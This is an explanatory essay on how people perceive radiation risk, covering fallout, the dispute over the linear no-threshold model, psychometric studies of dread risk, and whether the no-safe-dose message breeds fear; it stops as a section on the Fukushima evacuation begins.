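Strontium-90 falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk while their bones are growing. The AEC measured it in "sunshine units" until the congressional committee found the name misleading and changed it to "strontium units". Lewis calculated that 100 units, the level the AEC considered safe for the public, would cause 500 to 1,000 cases of leukaemia.

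Starting in 1958, scientists and residents in some American and British communities tested their own food because they resented the government's control of the data. According to Higuchi, they found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit how little science supported their assurances. In St. Louis, a citizens' committee asked parents to send their children's baby teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. The first results, in 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. The survey gave parents evidence that fallout was in their children's bodies, but it measured only exposure and could not show whether any child had been harmed.

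The nuclear powers paused their tests in late 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed them in September 1961. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy granted in a televised speech about the treaty that the number of children with cancer might seem statistically small. He said it was "not a statistical issue" and that the loss of even one life should concern everyone.

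Higuchi gives equal weight to fear of fallout and to underground testing in explaining the treaty, because testing underground let governments keep developing weapons without contaminating milk. He also finds that the fallout controversy strengthened a perceived distinction between military and civilian atomic energy, so a risk people rejected from bombs could still seem acceptable from reactors.

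### Calabrese's charge against the 1956 panel

Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, argues that the Academy's genetics panel deceived the public. In *On the origins of the linear no-threshold (LNT) dogma* (2015), he accuses the geneticists of misrepresenting the scientific record for ideological reasons and concludes that today's policies on cancer risk rest on fraud. In *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, Calabrese and Giordano (2022) add that private letters from four panel members show a third party wrote the report to the public.

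Calabrese's supporters asked *Science* in 2015 to retract the panel's summary. They quoted a 1957 letter in which one geneticist admitted to another that, for the sake of research in their field, they were "willing to stretch a point when necessary". The journal refused. *Calabrese details reasons he is not satisfied with Science Magazine’s “final” answer*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, includes Calabrese's response that the panel had covered up the poor quality of its data.

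The letter is embarrassing and is reasonable evidence that some geneticists welcomed the public alarm because it might bring them money. It doesn't show that they disbelieved the claim about small doses. The published summary also makes a cover-up seem unlikely, because it called one of its main calculations "disappointingly vague", put the uncertainty at a factor of ten, and reported that some members did not find the calculation meaningful.

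Jan Beyea, a nuclear physicist, checked the charges against the literature of the time. In *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science*, he reports that the panel suppressed no calculations and that the evidence then available overwhelmingly favoured a straight-line relationship between radiation dose and mutations. Raman and Jha also defend Ray-Chaudhuri's experiment, which Calabrese had faulted for poor temperature control and a change in the strain of fly. They point out that Ray-Chaudhuri repeated it eight times with consistent results and discussed its limitations openly.

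Even if Calabrese were right about the 1956 panel, that would not discredit the linear model. In *Response to Calabrese and Selby “Mistakes discovered”*, Little, Ainsbury and colleagues explain that the model now rests mainly on studies of cancer in people, including bomb survivors and nuclear workers. They trace its use in radiation protection to the 1960s, when ICRP adopted it in its recommendations as a cautious assumption and acknowledged that it might be wrong.

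The inherited harm that the panel warned about has never been detected in humans. According to Undark, a later Academy committee reported in 2006 that studies of the bomb survivors' children had found no significant genetic effects. The committee judged the risk too small to detect even in these heavily exposed families, and it kept the linear model for cancer.

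## Dread risk and how psychologists measure it

The fallout polls of the 1950s showed that many Americans were worried, but not which features of radiation worried them. In the 1970s psychologists began studying such questions with psychometric research, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. Their most repeated finding is that a group of qualities called dread risk best predicts how risky people judge a hazard to be.

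The work began with the question of how safe is safe enough. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using economic data on the risks people already accepted to answer it, and ICRP used similar reasoning to set its 1977 dose limits. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues instead asked people directly, in a study published in 1978.

### From ratings to factors

The 76 participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses. Some scored the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, giving 10 to the least risky and 20 to anything twice as risky. Others scored the benefits. Everyone then rated all 30 on nine seven-point scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well scientists know it, whether skill can prevent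 harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

The researchers averaged the answers, so that each hazard had one number per scale. They then used factor analysis, which finds scales that rise and fall together. Invented ratings of four hazards on four scales show how it works:

| Hazard | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Harm is delayed | Unknown to those exposed |
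|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Flying | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Food colouring | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Bicycles | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Hazards that score high in the first column also tend to score high in the second. The correlation is 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The third and fourth columns match equally well, but both are almost unrelated to the first two. Factor analysis replaces each matching group with a single score, called a factor. Here the first factor is the average of the first two columns, and the second is the average of the last two. Nuclear power scores 6.5 on both factors, flying 6.5 on the first and 1.5 on the second, food colouring 1.5 and 6.5, and bicycles 1.5 on both. The two factors preserve 96% of the variation in the original four columns.

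With real ratings the groups overlap, and a computer works out how much weight each scale should have. A scale's correlation with a factor is called its "loading" on that factor. In the example, "kills many at once" has a loading of 0.98 on the first factor and zero on the second. Researchers name the factors themselves after looking at the loadings, and someone else might call the first factor "disaster" instead of "dread".

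The 1978 team found two factors, which it called technological risk and severity. Later researchers renamed them unknown risk and dread risk. Slovic's 1987 review in *Science* presented a larger study, with 81 hazards rated on 18 scales. Hazards scored high on dread risk when people saw them as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, dreaded and unfair in who bears the risk and who benefits. They scored high on unknown risk when people saw them as unobservable, new, slow to cause harm and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. People wanted more government regulation of hazards with higher dread scores.

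### Lay and expert rankings

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared how League members, students, members of a service club and a small group of experts in risk assessment ranked the 30 items. League members and students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, club members ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th. But the experts ranked X-rays seventh, while League members ranked them 22nd.

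The experts' scores followed the estimated number of deaths per year so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay people's scores were only moderately related to annual deaths. For nuclear power, much of the difference came from what people expected in a bad year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over 25% expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it were about two million to one in any year with 100 reactors running. The estimate of 3,300 leaves out cancers that would appear years later, which respondents may have had in mind, but some of their estimates were still extremely high.

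The size of the gap may depend on which experts researchers ask. Lennart Sjöberg (2006) argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that experts generally perceive risk much as the public does, except when they assess risks they are also responsible for managing, which they judge to be drastically smaller.

### Why X-rays and nuclear power score differently

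Americans receive far more radiation from medicine than from nuclear plants, so dose cannot explain why people rate nuclear power as riskier. Ratings on the nine scales may help explain the difference. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study online in August 2013 with 75 Americans and the same 30 items (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). The table gives the average ratings from the 2013 study.

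| Scale (1 to 7) | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.08 | 3.86 |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.39 | 5.74 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.59 | 3.89 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.47 | 2.32 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.19 | 3.52 |
| New to old | 3.73 | 4.90 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 5.97 | 2.01 |
| Common to dreaded | 5.28 | 2.49 |
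| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 3.19 |

The largest gap between nuclear power and X-rays, almost four points, is on whether the hazard kills many people at once. The gaps on dread and fatality are both over two points. The two technologies score nearly the same on the two knowledge scales, so ignorance about radiation can't account for much of the difference. Participants gave nuclear power an overall risk score of 64 and X-rays a score of 20.

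The 1978 pattern largely held in 2013. Respondents in the two surveys ranked the 30 hazards in much the same order of risk, with a correlation of 0.83, and two factors again accounted for most of the variation in the nine scales (84%, against 80% in 1978). Nuclear power was extreme on both factors in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth on unknown risk. People still saw it as catastrophic, but slightly less so than in 1978, even though the Fukushima accident had happened only two years earlier. Both samples were small and the people in them differed, so these shifts are rough estimates.

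Researchers have used the same approach in countries such as Norway, Hungary and Korea. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024) extends the nine scales to 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence.

### Dread before and after Chernobyl

In early April 1986, a few weeks before the Chernobyl reactor exploded, Timothy McDaniels happened to give a risk questionnaire to 22 mid-career students at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) reports that 19 different students from the same programme answered the same questions in late May. To measure dread, McDaniels asked the students whether people had learned to live with the risk and could think about it reasonably calmly, or had "great dread" of it, "on the level of a gut reaction".

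Average dread of nuclear power rose from 5.36 to 5.84. The severity rating, meaning how certain a mishap was to kill, fell from 5.52 to 4.84. McDaniels suggests this was because officials had confirmed few deaths from Chernobyl by late May. The students also thought that people exposed to the risk knew more about it than before.

The groups were small, so the evidence is weak. McDaniels's statistical test gave a probability of 6% for the change in dread, but the rise of 0.48 is only slightly larger than its standard error of 0.43. Dread was also high before the accident, which left less room for it to rise on the scale. Still, dread and severity moved in opposite directions, even though factor analysis usually groups them together.

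### Sjöberg's objection to averages

Sjöberg's main objection is to averaging people's ratings. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* calls the model's explanatory power a "statistical illusion" that comes from analysing mean values. With individual ratings, the factors explain only about 20% of the variation in perceived risk. They explain perhaps 15% of the variation in how much risk people will tolerate, according to Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*.

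Averaging ratings across people can greatly increase how much of the variation in perceived risk dread appears to explain. Suppose people broadly agree on which hazards are worse, but each person also has quirks that differ from one scale to the next. If the quirks are large enough, dread might explain only 20% of the variation in individual ratings of risk. Averaging over 76 people would cancel nearly all the quirks, and dread would then explain about 97%. The 97% figure describes differences between hazards, while the 20% figure also reflects disagreements between people.

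Averages are therefore suitable for studying why the public worries more about nuclear power than about X-rays, but they can't explain why one person opposes a reactor and a neighbour welcomes it. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, agree that averaging inflates the relationships, but add that most critics stopped averaging and, at the same time, switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, kept the comparison between hazards and found that using individual ratings reduced explanatory power much less than critics had reported. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) found that the factors are also more informative about individuals than researchers had thought.

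Sjöberg also objects that the usual scales leave out important qualities. Times Higher Education reports that opposition to nuclear waste sites depends mostly on people seeing the hazard as "unnatural", which none of the nine scales measures. Sjöberg finds that novelty has little weight and that dread, as usually measured, is a weak predictor. Repeating the studies does not answer these objections if each new study uses the same scales and averaging.

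### Is dread an emotion?

The word "dread" suggests fear, but a high score on the dread factor doesn't show that anyone is afraid. Only one of the nine scales is about dread, and its wording concerns how "people" feel, not how the respondent feels. The factor combines that scale with others. Fox-Glassman and Weber list the loadings from both surveys, and the mixture has changed:

| Scale | Loading in 1978 | Loading in 2013 |
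|---|---|---|
| Likely to be fatal | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Dreaded | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Kills many at once | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Involuntary | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Controllable | −0.24 | −0.88 |

In 1978 the dread factor mostly reflected whether a mishap would be fatal, which explains its original name, "severity", and had almost nothing to do with choice. *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception* (2024), a study of consumer products, found a "dread" factor that combined severity, worry and likelihood of injury, while control belonged to another factor. "Dread" may therefore mean rather different things in different papers.

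*Judging dread* (Griffiths, 2015) tested the role of emotion by giving 1,838 people in 28 countries questionnaires with either emotional or neutral wording. The emotional wording mainly affected answers about personal control and voluntary choice. It did not change estimates of how severe the consequences would be, which had much more influence on how people judged the risk. Griffiths concludes that the dread factor is primarily an unemotional measure of severity. However, the experiment varied only the wording, and people could bring strong feelings about nuclear power to the questionnaire that neutral wording would not remove.

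*Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* (2025) says that other research on health risks uses one set of questions to measure how severe and likely a harm seems and another to measure feelings such as fear. Studies of whether people are afraid of radiation should probably do the same.

### Gigerenzer's dread risk and the roads after September 11

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses "dread risk" differently, to mean an unlikely event that kills many people at once. His definition describes the event itself, whereas Slovic's dread risk is a score built from people's ratings. The two overlap for a reactor explosion or a plane crash. But a hazard that kills people one at a time can have a fairly high dread score if people see it as fatal and beyond their control, without being a dread risk in Gigerenzer's sense.

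Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, asked whether Americans who avoided flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001 died on the roads instead. Air travel that October was 20% lower than a year earlier. Before the attacks, Americans had been driving about 0.9% more than in the previous year, and in the 12 months afterwards the increase was around 3%. At first it was greatest on rural interstate highways, which people use for long trips, and it later faded.

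Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in those 12 months with the average for 1996 to 2000, adjusted for a small increase earlier in 2001. There were 1,505 more than expected. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that makes about 1,595 extra deaths, six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

This estimate comes from national totals, and Gigerenzer warns that it can't rule out every other explanation. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* raises the possibility of an ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups. Nobody knows how many of the dead would otherwise have flown. Some people may also have driven to avoid the queues at new security checks.

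Fatal crashes rose by roughly 4%, but the growth rate of driving rose by only about two percentage points. Extra miles alone would not explain this many deaths unless those miles were unusually dangerous, and interstates are safer than most roads. Stress may have made people drive worse. The estimate of extra deaths also depends heavily on the baseline. For October to December 2001, Gigerenzer's method gives about 336, and another method gives 1,018. There is good evidence that road deaths rose, but it is less clear how many of the extra deaths were caused by fear of flying.

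The harm also depends on what people do instead. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more, and road deaths fell. The American deaths are an example of replacement harm, which is harm from what people use instead, or do without, when they give up something they fear.

### Social amplification

Ratings show how people see a hazard at one moment, but they don't explain how an accident with few casualties can change a whole industry. Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) tried to explain this in *The Social Amplification of Risk* by comparing society to a stereo receiver.

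In their framework, an event such as a leak produces information, which reaches the public through "stations": scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it and passes on a changed version, perhaps with a symbol such as "big business" attached. People respond, for instance by protesting or refusing to buy a product. These responses cause secondary effects, such as lower property values or stricter regulation, which can spread to other companies and technologies.

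The leading example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues judged that the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter rules, less use of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power. The Japanese tuna panic of 1954, which official inspections made worse, also fits the framework.

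Society can also make a risk seem smaller, which the framework calls attenuation. Its examples include smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon in homes. Radon supplies much of the average natural radiation dose, yet people show little interest in it, which we would not expect if they simply feared radiation.

Kasperson and colleagues reject any division between a "true" risk and a "distorted" one. That makes "amplification" hard to define, because it requires a baseline for the public response. They use experts' assessments as that baseline, while arguing that those assessments leave out real harms, such as lost confidence in institutions. They presented the framework as a first step and left open whether it could predict which events would cause a strong reaction; as it stands, it is better at describing a reaction afterwards.

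### Error or reasonable concern

Slovic ended his 1987 review by arguing that laypeople sometimes lack information, but their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out. Death counts don't show whether people chose a risk or whether those who bear it also benefit. Schweitzer made the same kind of objection to bomb tests in 1957.

Catastrophe is harder to judge. Suppose one technology kills ten people every year, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000. Both cause ten deaths a year on average, and Kasperson and colleagues point out that conventional risk analysis treats them as equal. One reason to treat them differently is that killing 10,000 people at once could destroy a town and overwhelm its hospitals, which adds harm that the number of deaths doesn't include. Another is that the average for the second technology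 is much less certain. People could find a mistake about the first from a few years of records, but if the real chance of the disaster were 1 in 100, the second would cause 100 deaths a year on average, and people might not find out for decades.

These arguments do not fully explain the League members' ranking of nuclear power, because the researchers had told participants to consider the risk of dying, not everything they disliked about a technology. Some participants also expected disasters far larger than the official worst case. Beliefs about the risk of dying or the size of a disaster can be factually wrong. An objection to living near a reactor without having agreed to it is a judgement about fairness, which accident statistics cannot refute. The same person may hold both views, and a dread score of 7 doesn't show which matters more to them.

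One test is whether the concern remains after someone learns the numbers. Gigerenzer recommends telling people that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight, though he accepts that this won't change everyone's behaviour. He doubts that a wish for control fully explains the fear of flying, because car passengers also have little control and are seldom afraid. A traveller who knows the figures and still dislikes flying isn't necessarily mistaken, but it is a mistake to drive across the country because driving seems safer.

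## Did the no-safe-dose message cause the dread?

A high dread score shows how people see a hazard, but not how they came to see it that way. Many critics of LNT think experts frightened the public by telling it that every dose of radiation does harm. The American nuclear engineer Theodore Rockwell argued in *Fear of Radiation Is Killing People and Endangering the Planet Too* that people fear nuclear technology because its own experts taught them that even very small doses are dangerous.

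The argument has four premises:

1. The public heard that no dose of radiation is safe.
2. People took this to mean that any dose is a danger to them.
3. They dread radiation because of that belief.
4. They act on the dread, for instance by refusing X-rays or opposing reactors.

LNT could also do harm by frightening officials, even if the public never heard the "no safe dose" message. Siegel, Pennington and Sacks (2016), in *Low-dose radiation exposure should not be feared*, blame the evacuation around Fukushima on the Japanese government's fear that any exposure would cause cancer.

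### The critics' case

Rockwell blamed his own profession. He said nuclear specialists, not Greenpeace or the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, invented LNT, collective dose and the idea of guaranteeing the safety of nuclear waste for a million years. In his account, they believed they could meet even the strictest requirements and did not foresee how many more "what ifs" people would raise.

In a 2015 article quoted by Undark, Jeffry Siegel and James Welsh argued that overestimating radiation risks with LNT may do more harm than underestimating them. Siegel, Pennington and Sacks say the public's "paralyzing" fear leads patients to reject X-rays and CT scans that might save their lives. They want regulators to adopt a threshold, partly to free people from this fear.

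In an opinion article for radiation protection specialists, Lindberg (2021) argues more carefully that people have to rely on experts to interpret radiation because they can't see or feel it. When experts argue about small doses without mentioning how small the risk is, campaigners and journalists do the interpreting. Lindberg's example is a Greenpeace report on the plan to release treated water from Fukushima into the sea. Of nine major news outlets that covered it, many ran headlines suggesting that the water could damage DNA, and the vast majority did not put the claim in context.

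Lindberg thinks the dispute over low doses has played a crucial role in "reinforcing" fear that also comes from images of nuclear war, cancer and catastrophic accidents. This claim is weaker than Rockwell's and easier to defend. It is also compatible with LNT. Lindberg points out that even if the model is right, the risk from a year of background radiation is very small.

Some defenders of LNT accept part of this. John Boice and Roy Shore, of the US council that advises on radiation protection, told Undark that small doses evoke fears out of proportion to the risk. But they blamed those fears on scientists and health workers "of questionable legitimacy" who exaggerate the effects, not on LNT.

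### Who heard the message

*Addressing Risk Perceptions of Low-Dose Radiation Exposure* (Hurlbert, Shasko and Neetz, 2022) reports a telephone survey of 1,104 people in Saskatchewan and 1,008 in Ontario, conducted between November 2019 and July 2020. Over 70% believed that even a few microsieverts (thousandths of a millisievert) of radiation might harm their health. If the LNT model is correct, they were right, because five microsieverts would add about one chance in 3.6 million of cancer.

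The belief is therefore common, at least in these two provinces. But the answers don't show where people got it. Someone who had never heard of LNT but thought of radiation as a poison would probably have given the same answer.

Patients often don't hear the message from their doctors. *Radiological informed consent in cardiovascular imaging* describes a survey of adults who had CT scans in an American emergency department. Only 7% said that anyone had told them about the risks, and only 3% believed that the scan had raised their lifetime risk of cancer. These figures are far below the Canadian 70%, though the questions and the people were different. Perhaps many people believe that radiation in general is harmful at any dose but don't think of it during a scan.

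### Whether people think in terms of dose

Toxicologists say that the dose makes the poison. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic asked whether the public agrees. They gave a questionnaire about chemicals to 170 toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, and later asked more than 3,000 people across the United States some of the questions. (The full paper appeared in 1992 under the names Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic.)

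Lay people tended to see a chemical as either safe or dangerous, and seemed to equate even a small exposure to a carcinogen with almost certain harm. Fewer than half of the Portland sample, and fewer than a quarter of the national one, recognised that exposure to a carcinogen doesn't make a person likely to get cancer. About 30% did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million was too small to worry about. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, found the same insensitivity to dose among 1,506 Canadians. By contrast, 83% of the study's 150 Canadian toxicologists disagreed that someone exposed to a carcinogen will probably get cancer.

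This supports the premise that people would take "no safe dose" to mean "any dose is a danger to me". But it also makes the message a less important cause. If people already sort things into safe and dangerous, hearing that large doses of radiation cause cancer would be enough to make them fear small ones, and announcing a safe threshold might not have reassured them much.

There are reasons to be cautious about applying this to radiation. The questions were about chemicals, and American regulators often assume no threshold for carcinogenic chemicals too, so respondents may have absorbed a similar message from them. In *How Exposed Is Exposed Enough?*, MacGregor, Slovic and Malmfors (1999) note signs that lay people and toxicologists judge exposure differently. A respondent who takes "exposed" to mean "exposed to a harmful amount" would look less sensitive to dose than they are.

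People can think about dose. Neil and colleagues found that they recognise its importance for prescription drugs. Andrew Maidment, a hospital physicist, complained to Undark that patients think two CT scans carry twice the risk of one. Those patients are thinking about dose, and under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model they are right.

### The same message about other hazards

*The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that surveys consistently show the public sees nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and radon as much lower ones. Regulators apply LNT to X-rays and radon as well as to reactors. If the model by itself produced dread, people should dread X-rays and radon more than nuclear power, because they deliver far more of the average person's dose. *Risk Perceptions* (Bostrom) describes a 1987 US Environmental Protection Agency study in which experts put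 indoor radon at or near the top of 31 environmental problems. Opinion polls from about the same time ranked indoor air pollution much lower.

Rockwell's side could reasonably reply that people may dread reactors more than X-rays because they have heard more warnings about reactors. The model covers X-rays too, but patients seldom hear the message, while campaigners have often repeated it about reactors.

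The reply works less well for radon. The Environmental Protection Agency tells householders directly that radon has no known safe level, and most people still show little interest. Radon is natural, and no company puts it in homes. In the Canadian survey, 56% of the public thought natural chemicals were less harmful than man-made ones.

Officials have also used the phrase about things that aren't radioactive. The World Health Organization stated in January 2023 that no level of drinking is safe, and it has said much the same about lead and second-hand smoke. Many people keep drinking even though they know alcohol can harm them. They chose to drink, they enjoy it, and they had years of experience with it before they heard the warning. Lead is a closer match to radiation, because people can't detect it in their water and children don't choose to swallow it.

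People can rate a risk as high without avoiding it. The Canadian public rated smoking the highest health risk in the 1992 survey, as the toxicologists did, yet millions of Canadians smoked. The survey can't show whether the phrase "no safe level" had any effect, because the public knew that smoking had killed a great many people at ordinary doses.

These comparisons make it unlikely that the message alone produces dread, though it could add to dread where other conditions are right. Slovic explains the gap by saying that people trust doctors more than nuclear plant managers and can see what they personally gain from an X-ray. Jenkins-Smith (2021), in *Public Perspectives on the Risks (and Benefits) of Radiation*, similarly finds that Americans judge the risk of radiation together with the benefits of the technology that produces it. These judgements shift after accidents and other events.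 LNT has been in place since the 1960s, so it can't by itself explain why fear rises in one year and falls in another.

### Belief without avoidance

The Canadian telephone surveys also allow a rough check on whether people act on the belief. Over 70% of respondents thought that a dose far smaller than that of a chest X-ray might harm them, but only 15% had ever declined an X-ray, and some of those may have had reasons other than radiation. About 25% called radiation from nuclear power plants dangerous or very dangerous, and 9% said this of chest X-rays.

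*Acceptability of adding a non-contrast abdominal CT scan* reports interviews with people at a British lung-screening programme who were offered an extra scan for kidney cancer. Of those who accepted, sixteen remembered reading or hearing that radiation was a risk, but only one was concerned about it. Some said they trusted that the health service wouldn't offer the scan if it were unsafe. People who attend CT screening are probably less worried about radiation than average, but the interviews show that someone can remember the message and not be afraid.

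Rockwell's own evidence also weakens the argument. To persuade other engineers to speak up, Rockwell pointed out that shoppers had readily accepted irradiated food and that viewers had responded three to one in favour of a television programme sympathetic to nuclear power. If both claims were true, the message had not left most people too afraid to use nuclear technology.

Refusals do happen, and some people do oppose reactors. But they may do so because they worry about cost, waste or weapons, so their opposition is weak evidence of dread and even weaker evidence that the no-safe-dose message caused it.

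### Experiments on precautionary advice

The best experimental evidence comes from research on mobile phones. Their radio waves are not ionizing radiation, and most health authorities see no convincing evidence that they do harm, but many governments still recommend precautions. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) tested how such advice affects people who read it.

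In their first experiment, 246 students and employees at the University of Innsbruck read a short text saying that current limits on "electrosmog", a popular name for electromagnetic fields, protect the public adequately. Some also read about one of three precautions: keeping exposure "as low as possible", keeping masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to tighten its limits tenfold. Those who did felt more threatened than those who read only the basic text. The evidence was slightly weaker for "as low as possible", the wording closest to ALARA, where a difference that large would arise by chance 7% of the time.

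Half the texts also said that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient. This sentence had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect it may have been too weak, but another possibility is that people pay more attention to what officials do about a risk than to what they say about it. A participant in one of the Canadian focus groups similarly called it inconsistent to tell patients that X-rays are harmless and then give them a heavy lead blanket. If officials' actions do matter more, ALARA may have frightened people more than LNT did.

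A second experiment, with 84 people, described a different kind of precaution, in which residents were involved in decisions about where to put masts. The description lowered trust in public health protection and did not significantly change how threatened people felt. *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, a later experiment, again found that precautions could raise perceived risk and did not increase trust.

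The effects are small. Böhmert (2018), in *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, pooled the available experiments and found that precautionary advice raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.14 standard deviations and of masts by 0.18. An increase of 0.18 would move a person of average concern to about the 57th percentile. In Böhmert's own experiments, the advice did not increase people's anxiety, or the symptoms they reported when they believed a wireless antenna was switched on. Explaining why the precautions worked made readers see more risk in going without them.

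So advice like ALARA can make a hazard seem riskier, but nobody has shown that it creates dread. The experiments mostly measured people's reactions soon after they read a single text. Decades of repetition might have a larger effect, or people might get used to the advice and ignore it.

Studies of radiation itself have mostly tested reassuring messages. In Sahagún-Aguilar and Hurlbert (2026), *Dynamics of Canadian perceptions of low-dose radiation following science-based educational communication sessions*, 150 people in three provinces watched a scientist's ten-minute recorded talk and discussed one of two graphics. One compared small doses with everyday sources, and the other described safety rules in hospitals and nuclear plants. Views of low-dose radiation generally became more favourable, but about 15% of the people who already had a favourable view became neutral after seeing the everyday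 comparisons. The study had no control group, and participants knew that a university was running the sessions, so some may have given the answers they thought it wanted.

*Risk Perception and Anxiety Regarding Radiation*, a review of research after Fukushima, describes meetings and seminars that reduced anxiety about radiation. By contrast, in a randomised trial, a programme aimed at depressed mood improved people's mental health but left their anxiety about radiation unchanged. These results suggest that the anxiety depends at least partly on what people believe about radiation, which helps the critics' case, but they don't show that those beliefs came from the no-safe-dose message.

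### The bomb, contagion and distrust

Lindberg and Undark both emphasise the atomic bomb and the images that followed it, from mushroom clouds to films about radioactive monsters. The bomb's effect is hard to separate from the message's, because most people first heard that no dose was safe in the 1950s, in arguments about bomb tests. But neither the bomb nor the message made people reject nuclear power straight away. Many people then opposed fallout but accepted reactors, so something later must have helped to turn them against reactors.

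Radiation's invisibility is a weaker explanation. Radon and X-rays are invisible too, so invisibility can't explain why people dread nuclear power more, though it does make them depend on whoever tells them about the danger.

Ideas of contagion explain some fears that LNT can't. A mother phoned Maidment to ask whether it was safe to hug her son, whose broken leg had been X-rayed three weeks before. Under LNT, the X-ray slightly raised the boy's risk of cancer, but not his mother's. One phone call proves little, but Neil and colleagues also found that lay people's beliefs about carcinogens fitted a model of contagion or contamination, in which even a small contact can pass on the full harm.

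Distrust fits well with the difference in how people react to radiation from hospitals and from nuclear plants, and it may determine how they react to the "no safe dose" message. Sahagún-Aguilar and Hurlbert cite the earlier Canadian surveys, in which 65% of respondents had little trust in what the government told them about low-dose radiation but only 6.5% distrusted scientists. When a scientist says there is no safe dose, someone who distrusts the government can take it as an admission that officials have been hiding something.

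Fear can also lead to strict rules, the reverse of the order the critics describe. In April 2012, after Fukushima, Japan cut its limit for radioactive caesium in milk from 200 to 50 becquerels per kilogram, which is about the level of natural radioactivity from potassium in milk. *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population after a Nuclear Accident* attributes such cuts in Japan and Europe to shoppers' reluctance to buy food with any trace of contamination. The lower limits may then have made shoppers more suspicious of food that had been legal the month before.

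The evidence fits Lindberg's claim, that the message reinforces fear, better than Rockwell's claim, that it is the main cause. Benefit, trust and the prospect of catastrophe explain the difference in fear between reactors and X-rays better than the message does. How much the message adds to the fear is unknown.

### An experiment on the message itself

There seems to be no published randomised experiment on the no-safe-dose message. Jan Beyea, who defends LNT, told Undark that the field was "completely dropping the ball on social science research". An experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could describe a 0.1 mSv dose to everyone, then tell one group nothing about the risk, a second that no dose is safe, and a third that no dose is safe but that this one adds about 1 chance in 180,000 of cancer. Within each group, they could vary whether the dose was said to come from a hospital,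 radon or a nuclear plant.

If Rockwell is right, the bare message should raise dread whatever the source. If missing context is the problem, as Lindberg believes, adding the number should remove most of that increase. If people don't think in terms of dose, the number should make little difference. To detect an effect as small as the one for phone masts, the researchers would need nearly 500 people for each message and source. They should measure fear separately from perceived risk, ask again some weeks later, and record behavior, such as ordering a radon test or accepting a scan.

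Such an experiment could measure how the message affects people now. Most participants would already have heard it, along with a great deal about Hiroshima and Chernobyl, so a small effect would not rule out a larger one on people who first heard it in 1957.

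## Deaths from evacuation after Fukushima

Critics of the no-safe-dose message often cite the evacuation around the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant as proof that fear of radiation can kill. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the aftermath of the 2011 disaster, while UNSCEAR knows of no harm to residents' health from the radiation. The evacuees could have died because of fear, official dose limits, bad planning, the tsunami, or some mixture of these, and that contrast doesn't show which.

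### The evacuation of March 2011

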